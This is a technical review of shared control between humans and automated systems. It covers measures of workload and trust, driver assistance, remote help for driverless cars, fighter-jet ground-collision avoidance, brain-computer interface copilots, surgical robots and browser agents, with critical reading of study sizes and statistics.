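The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. The ratings are easy to collect, but they summarize the whole task, so brief overload may not show up. Researchers can also measure heart rate, or give people a second task to do at the same time and see how much worse they do at it.

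A higher trust score is not always better. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, calls trust calibrated when it exactly matches what the system can do. By this standard, the Volvo drivers who crashed trusted the car too much. Researchers can also measure trust by behaviour, such as how often a driver checks the road or overrides the machine, but someone may override a machine they trust because they enjoy steering.

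Researchers usually measure agency with a questionnaire too. A less direct method uses intentional binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when the action is voluntary. For example, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a quarter of a second later and estimates the delay. A shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency, although expectations about the timing can also affect it.

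Small samples limit all of these measures. The median user study in Hagenow and colleagues' survey had ten participants. If ten people each try two methods, the average difference between the methods must be about as large as its standard deviation across participants for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If a separate group of ten tries each method, the difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations. Rare failures are even harder to study. If none of ten people crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

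A small study can show a large effect, especially if nearly every participant improves, and it can reveal problems that the designers missed, but it cannot show that two methods are equally good. Student participants are usually young and healthy, and they have often used the system for less than an hour. Their results may not apply to an older driver, or to someone who will depend on a robot arm every day.

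### Help that responds to frustration

Liang, Tian and colleagues built a system that offers help when the operator seems frustrated, stressed, tired or sad (*Affective Shared Autonomy*, September 2026). It estimates these states from facial video, heart signals and arm movements. If their combined probability stays above a threshold for a second, the robot takes over one of its two arms and moves it to the next object while the person keeps controlling the other.

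Thirty people moved blocks and test tubes with the two arms, watching through a camera. Ten had no assistance, ten had assistance based on the geometry of the task, and ten had the frustration-based assistance. Afterwards they reviewed recordings and labelled how they had felt at selected moments. "Productive" here means feeling focused or happy.

| | No assistance | Geometry-based | Frustration-based |
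| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productive moments | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Negative moments | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Average share of the hardest task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |
| Mental workload on the easiest task (0–10) | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Feeling of overall control (0–10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Liang, Tian and colleagues emphasize that frustration-based help increased productive moments by up to 39.7 percent compared with no help, but geometry-based help accounts for about two thirds of that gain. Participants with frustration-based help also completed the least of the hardest task and were slightly less satisfied than those with geometry-based help.

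More surprisingly, people felt more in control with help than without it. They rated the robot's response to their steering about the same in all three groups, but rated their mastery of the task much higher with frustration-based help (8.4, compared with 6.1 without help). The higher control ratings would make sense if people were judging their control over the result. However, the paper reports no significance tests, and the groups are small. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, a study of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 2.6 points or more, and the highest and lowest control ratings differ by 1.6 points.

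It is also unclear whether the help came at the right moments. The software identified the participant's state correctly only 26 percent of the time. Always guessing "focused" would probably have been more accurate, since participants were productive most of the time. Researchers could test whether timing mattered by giving another group the same amount of help at random times.

### Evidence for possible remedies

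Showing what the machine will do could correct mistaken expectations like those of the Volvo drivers, but only if people notice the display. In the frustration study, participants focused so hard on the camera image that they overlooked messages about the assistance, and some ended up working against it. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* compares three displays in driving scenes of varying complexity, but its groups of six are too small to show which works best.

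Operators feel force feedback through the controls, so they do not have to look at a display. Some lane-keeping systems turn the steering wheel with a motor while the driver holds it, and Rosenberg's virtual fixtures improved performance in a similar way. However, operators cannot tell from the force alone why the machine is acting. In the frustration study, the handle moved by itself during assistance, yet conflicts over control still occurred.

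Some direct evidence supports letting users adjust how much help they get. In a pilot study by Gopinath, Jain and Argall, all 17 participants found a level of assistance they were satisfied with. Adjustable assistance accommodates different preferences, but a user who chooses less help may also take on more risk. Designers could let people adjust how strongly a copilot steers toward a goal while keeping a safety filter on at all times.

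The Volvo study showed that attention monitoring changes where people look. Whether it prevents crashes is less certain, because the car braked by itself in the only experiment without reminders. Alternatively, the machine could take over when the driver looks away. *Adaptive automation* describes a simulator test of this, but each drive lasted under six minutes and included no obstacles or other traffic.

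Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver has to stay active. In the second case, the person can drive while the machine helps only when needed. The best evidence for this approach comes from Oh and colleagues' racing experiment, in which the smooth safety filter made driving safer without significantly reducing drivers' sense of control. Such a filter avoids long periods of passive monitoring, but it would not have protected drivers from the garbage bag on Volvo's test track, which the car could not detect.

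## Where shared autonomy is used in safety-critical tasks

Some shared autonomy systems are used routinely on roads, in fighter aircraft and in operating theatres, while others exist only in laboratories and simulators. These systems differ in who has final authority, meaning whose command prevails when the person and the machine disagree. Final authority is separate from the share of control, α. If a car steers itself along a motorway for an hour, α is 1 the whole time, but the driver still has final authority if turning the wheel overrides the car.

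### Driver assistance in ordinary cars

Lane-keeping assistance uses a camera to locate the lane markings and a motor to turn the steering wheel when the car drifts toward one of them. The motor and the driver's hands act on the same steering column, so their torques add. If the motor pushes left with 2 newton metres and the driver pushes right with 5, the net torque is 3 newton metres to the right. Designers keep the motor weak enough for the driver to overpower, so the driver has final authority.

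Automatic emergency braking and steering act only when a collision is close, like the last-moment filter in the racing experiment. Steering can avoid some collisions that braking cannot. The car in the earlier braking example needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it moves 2 m to the side in about 0.9 seconds while travelling 18 m forward. At 10 m/s, braking takes 6 m and swerving takes 9 m, so steering has an advantage only at higher speeds. Steering also needs free space beside the obstacle, and a mistaken swerve can hit someone in the next lane.

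Supervised driving systems do most of the driving. Tesla sells one as "Full Self-Driving", but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on driverless cars by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that a person has to supervise it constantly. The driver has final authority but may not use it in time, as Volvo's test-track study showed.

A fair comparison of crash rates sets such systems against human drivers on the same kinds of road. Suppose people crash once per million kilometres on city streets and once per four million on motorways, and drive equally far on both. Their overall rate is 0.625 crashes per million kilometres. A system that made no difference to safety but was used only on motorways would have a rate of 0.25, and would appear to make driving two and a half times safer.

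### Remote help for driverless cars

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, but people can help it from a distance. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven US companies how they use such helpers. Their replies describe remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice while the software continues to drive, and remote driving, in which the person controls the car directly.

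Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told a senator that its specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. The truck's software sends a request when it needs help, for example at an unusual road closure, and follows the specialist's advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. The advice is therefore an input to the software's policy, which alone determines the final action.

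Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a similar arrangement. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. So few agents are enough because they do not watch the cars. In its reply to the senator, Waymo said that the software requests help when a situation is ambiguous, and usually resolves it before an agent answers. An agent might check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion, or delay it if, for example, a cyclist is about to cross the path.

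Waymo leaves all real-time collision avoidance to the car and accepts that, as with the learning agents that request help, nobody is ready to intervene if the software fails to recognize a danger.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, for instance to move a car out of a dangerous position. Tesla says an operator can take direct control only at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool for getting a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. A remote agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

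One reason for such low speeds is connection delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. With a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, a remote driver's response would reach the car half a second after the event even if the driver reacted instantly. In that time, a car travels about 7 m at 50 km/h and about 2 m at 10 mph. The delay matters much less when an agent advises a stationary car.

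The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that average one-way delays reached 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures, and that no federal standard sets how much delay is acceptable. All seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their cars. Waymo argued that the number of requests is misleading because many resolve themselves. Waymo could have answered this objection by publishing how often an agent's advice changed what a car did, but it treats that figure as a trade secret too.

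Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Comparing the same areas only partly accounts for differences in motorway driving. The figure also covers the cars and their remote helpers together, so it doesn't show how much the helpers contributed.

### A wrong answer at a school bus

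The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a case in which remote assistance made a car's behaviour worse. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car's software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

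There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the cause. Waymo had told regulators a month earlier that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update, after a federal inquiry into similar incidents.

All the companies had assured the senator that their software would reject dangerous advice. That protects against advice the software can check itself, such as a path with a cyclist in it. In Austin, the software had correctly stopped. It requested help because it was uncertain about a fact, and the agent got that same fact wrong. The agent's answer led the software to replace a safe action with an illegal one.

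A more cautious system could treat the answer as evidence instead of accepting it outright. Suppose the software gives an 80 percent probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives a probability of

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

that the signals are active after all. This is far too high to drive past children. If a second agent looks independently and also answers "No", the probability falls to about 1 percent. Waiting costs a few seconds, so the software could also require stronger evidence for driving on than for staying put.

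The agent who made the mistake was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain it. Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with local licences, and Senator Edward J. Markey's office suggested that a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence might have contributed to the mistake.

In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb. The agent helped only after the collision, as one would expect when the car handles emergencies alone.

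### Choosing between described manoeuvres

Remote agents advise a car in ordinary terms, such as whether a bus has its signals on. A related research system, SAFe-Copilot, uses descriptions to resolve conflicts between the car and a driver on board. Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAFe-Copilot* that averaging two paths destroys the intention behind each, as in the extreme example of the wheelchair that steers into the pillar.

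SAFe-Copilot first turns numbers into words. A very short planned path becomes "stop", and a path that ends far to one side becomes a turn. Brake pressure becomes one of five levels from "not applied" to "maximum". OpenAI's o3, a vision-language model, receives these descriptions, three camera images from the last second, and information about the driver, such as where they are looking. It infers what the driver is trying to do, then chooses the driver's plan, the car's plan or a combination. Conventional software turns the choice into steering and braking.

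In one scene, a driver steers left to avoid an open car door while traffic approaches in the opposite lane. The model identified the driver's reason for steering left and the risks, and combined the two plans into a safer one. It allowed the car to cross a solid yellow line temporarily. A comparison program with fixed rules did not, and overall it accepted only 53 to 60 percent of the correct human plans.

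The system can arbitrate whenever the driver intervenes, or it can request help when the car's planner is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by how much the planner's candidate paths differ from each other at one moment and how much their average changes from one moment to the next.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the first way with 40 simulated scenes and a mock driver, whose plans they had written in advance. They varied how often these plans were correct:

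| Correct plans from the mock driver | Right choices by SAFe-Copilot | Accepted human plans that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 93% | 88% |
| 25% | 90% | 80% |

The system never rejected a correct human plan, but with the least reliable driver, one in five of the plans it accepted was wrong. The figures in the last row are also inconsistent with its label. If the measures have their usual definitions, 40 percent of the mock driver's plans must have been correct, so this test may have been easier than labeled.

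The paper's best-known figure, that people agreed with the system's choices in 92 percent of cases, comes from an online survey of 38 respondents with an average of only 3.3 years of driving experience. For each scene, they saw three still images and a text description, then judged the proposed plan. In a follow-up question, respondents said they would have proposed the same plan in 76.9 percent of cases and thought the system's plan was better than their own in 8.8 percent. They had a better plan in mind but found the system's acceptable in 6.6 percent, and found the system's plan unacceptable in 5.3 percent.

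The survey measured whether a plan sounds sensible to someone with time to think. None of the respondents drove with the system, so the survey provides no evidence about whether drivers would accept being overruled or whether the car would carry out the plan safely.

Another simulation tested requests for help in 180 difficult scenarios. Collisions fell from 46 percent of scenarios with the car's planner alone to 39 percent with SAFe-Copilot, and the share of the route completed rose from 66 to 74 percent. The improvement was largest in unusual situations such as roadworks, where the planner alone tended to stop and not start again. A collision rate of 39 percent is very high, even for scenarios chosen to be hard. The model also has final authority over the driver, and Nguyen and colleagues leave checking its plans to future work.

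### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The strongest evidence from routine service concerns a much simpler system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It keeps F-16 fighter jets from flying into the ground when the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The system continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When any further delay would bring the path too close to the ground, the system takes over, rolls the plane upright and pulls the nose up. It returns control to the pilot once the plane is clear of the terrain.

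The moment of takeover depends on the dive, much as a car's stopping distance depends on its speed. Suppose a plane dives at 200 m/s, takes one second to roll upright, and then curves upward with an acceleration of 40 m/s². The curve is part of a circle with a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 m, so levelling out from a dive at angle θ costs

1,000 × (1 − cos θ) metres

of height. From a 30-degree dive, the plane loses 100 m during the roll and 134 m during the pull-up, so the system has to act at least 234 m above the ground. From a 60-degree dive, it needs 673 m. A real system adds a margin for errors in the map and the plane's position. The margin has to be small, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would resent a system that kept pulling them up.

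The system acts without the pilot's approval because an unconscious pilot could not give it. Defence Blog notes that a conscious pilot can override the system, which gives the pilot final authority. The override matters because any automatic system can act on bad data, as the Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed.

Flight tests of the system began in 2009, after nearly three decades of research, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The U.S. Air Force reports that the tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560 recoveries. An Air Force analysis estimated that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft.

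The system entered service in 2014 and was on more than 600 F-16s by 2016. In May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre because the high acceleration drained blood from the head. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how the system detected the coming crash and rolled the plane upright. The student later met the team that had tested the system, according to Edwards AFB, the air base where the team works.

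The US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed case in July 2020. That is roughly one aircraft saved per 360 aircraft-years of service, based on 600 aircraft over about six years. The count leaves out unnecessary takeovers and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it doesn't give a success rate. Still, each case by itself is strong evidence that the system can prevent crashes, because a plane in a steep dive with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed.

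The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that engineers are expanding and upgrading the system, known as Auto GCAS. It probably works so well because its task is narrow. It has three advantages that a car in traffic lacks: the ground doesn't move, no pilot wants to hit it, and the same recovery manoeuvre works almost everywhere.

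### Copilots for brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns recorded brain activity into commands for a cursor, a wheelchair or a robot arm. Electrodes implanted in the brain give clear signals but require surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) records through electrodes on the scalp, which is safer, but the signals are so weak and noisy that the decoded command is often wrong. An AI copilot can therefore help a great deal if it can infer the person's goal.

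Jonathan Kao's team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested an AI copilot for an EEG-based brain-computer interface and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. A decoder turned participants' EEG signals into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. The copilot inferred the goal from these movements and a camera's view of the scene, and helped guide the cursor or arm to it. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the study.

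Four people took part, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. They moved the cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used the robot arm to move four blocks to marked places on a table. All four completed both tasks significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant could not complete the block task without the copilot, but finished it in about six and a half minutes with it. His cursor control was almost four times better with the copilot, according to the publisher's press release on Scimex, *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*.

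Eduardo Fernández, who directs a bioengineering institute in Spain, calls the study a preliminary proof of concept in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). He points out that it was not a randomized trial, involved only one patient, and used tasks that did not represent everyday activities. The patient was also paralysed from the waist down, and people with that kind of paralysis can usually still use their hands, unlike many of those who would benefit most from a brain-controlled arm.

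The tasks also suited a copilot unusually well. Choosing one of eight targets takes only three yes-or-no answers' worth of information, so a rough indication of direction can be enough for the software to complete the task. Choosing among the many more possible goals in a kitchen would take more information.

Earlier research involved people who could not use their arms. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) tested a robot arm with two people who had tetraplegia, which affects both arms and legs. They controlled it through implanted electrodes, under an exemption that allows US researchers to test unapproved medical devices. One had used the implant for two and a half years and had practised the tasks while the system was being developed. The other had used it for two months and had never tried the tasks. In *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs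 With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding*, Handelman, Osborn and colleagues (2022) studied eating, an everyday activity that requires two arms. According to UCLA Samueli, implants are confined to small pilot trials more than two decades after their first demonstration.

A copilot can also remove errors without guessing a goal. *Copilot-Assisted Second-Thought Framework for Brain-to-Robot Hand Motion Decoding* (2026) uses EEG to decode the motion of a hand grasping and lifting an object. The decoded path sometimes reversed direction, so the copilot discards low-confidence points. This improved the path, but discarding too many points made it worse. The copilot cannot replace a bad point with a better one, so it doesn't help much when most of the signal is poor. Adding signals from the arm muscles also reduced the reversals, but some people with paralysis cannot produce these signals.

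A person who controls a robotic arm through a noisy EEG signal must use the same signal to stop it, unless they can also speak or press a button. If EEG is their only means of control, their final authority over the arm is difficult to guarantee. Designers therefore need a safe default for moments when the software can't determine what the person wants.

### Wheelchairs and surgical robots

For a wheelchair, the safe default is usually to stop. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that brain-controlled devices have mainly used shared control for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. Eighteen of the papers it reviewed (27 percent) explicitly discussed shared control. Others used it without calling it that, for example by letting the user choose an action that the device then carried out with its own sensors.

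If an EEG decoder sends a wheelchair two steering commands a second and 80 percent of them are correct, the wheelchair receives 24 wrong commands a minute. Most are harmless in an open hall, but a single one could cause a collision in a doorway. *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* describes a filter that interprets the decoded commands using the chair's surroundings. If a command points at a wall beside a door, the user probably meant the door. This inference makes the chair easier to use, but it is harder to verify than a rule that simply stops the chair in front of obstacles.

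Surgical robots use the virtual fixtures that Rosenberg introduced for remote work. In knee replacement with Stryker's Mako system, for example, the surgeon moves a saw attached to a robot arm. The robot lets the saw move freely inside the planned cutting area and resists when the saw reaches the boundary. In terms of blending, α is 0 inside the area and close to 1 for outward movement at the boundary. The surgeon decides whether, when and how fast to cut. To cut outside the boundary, they have to change the plan or set the robot aside.

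The robot needs the bone's position to put the boundary in the right place. The surgical team aligns the plan, often made from a scan, with the patient's knee. If the alignment is off by 2 mm, so is the boundary, and the surgeon feels firm resistance in the wrong place. The team therefore has to check the alignment before cutting, and the system has to track the leg in case it moves.

Robots for keyhole surgery, such as the da Vinci system, usually leave the surgeon in control throughout. The surgeon sits at a console, and the instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale. At a scale of three to one, a 3 cm hand movement moves the instrument 1 cm, and a tremor shrinks by the same factor. Software can filter the tremor further. The machine makes the movement more precise, but the surgeon chooses its direction, so this is close to manual control.

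### People and language-model agents in a browser

A person can also share a web browser with an agent based on a language model. *CowPilot* (2025) describes a browser extension with a fully autonomous mode and a copilot mode. In copilot mode, the person and the agent work together on complex tasks where the agent is more likely to make mistakes.

The agent proposes one action at a time, such as clicking a button or filling in a text box, and the extension highlights it on the page. The person can let the action go ahead, pause the agent or take over as often as they like. This is a form of switching in which the person can veto each step before it happens. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) used the same extension, with GPT-4o as the agent, to record how people and the agent worked together on real websites. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, includes both parties'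 actions, so researchers can study when people intervene.

A person and an AI sharing a browser can stop for a minute more safely than they could in a car, usually without any harm. The person has time to read and consider what the AI proposes, and takeover time hardly matters. But some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file without a backup, so a pause helps only if it comes before them.

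Asking for approval at every step can also make people careless. If one of an agent's 50 steps is a payment, a person who has approved dozens of harmless clicks may approve the payment without reading it. A filter could require approval only for irreversible actions, but it would need to recognize them, which can be difficult when a button labelled "Continue" completes a purchase.

### The cases side by side

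| Use | Final authority | How the actions combine | Safety constraint | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane-keeping | Driver | Torques add | Stay in the lane | Routine service |
| Supervised driving | Driver | Switching by takeover | Driver must notice danger | Routine service, test-track study |
| Remote assistance | Car's software | Advice is an input to the car's policy | Car rejects advice it detects as unsafe | Routine service, NTSB investigations |
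| Remote driving (Tesla) | Operator, within set limits | Switching | At most 10 mph | Company's description |
| *SAFe-Copilot* | Language model | Chooses or merges described plans | Model's judgment of the scene | Simulation, survey of 38 people |
| Auto GCAS | Pilot, by override | Switching at the last moment | Recovery path stays above the terrain | Flight tests, 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by July 2020 |
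| EEG copilot (UCLA) | User, through a noisy signal | Guidance toward an inferred goal | None described | Laboratory test with four people |
| Knee surgery robot | Surgeon, within the planned boundary | Filtering | Saw stays inside the boundary | Routine service |
| *CowPilot* | User | Alternating steps | Chance to veto each action | Research use on real websites |
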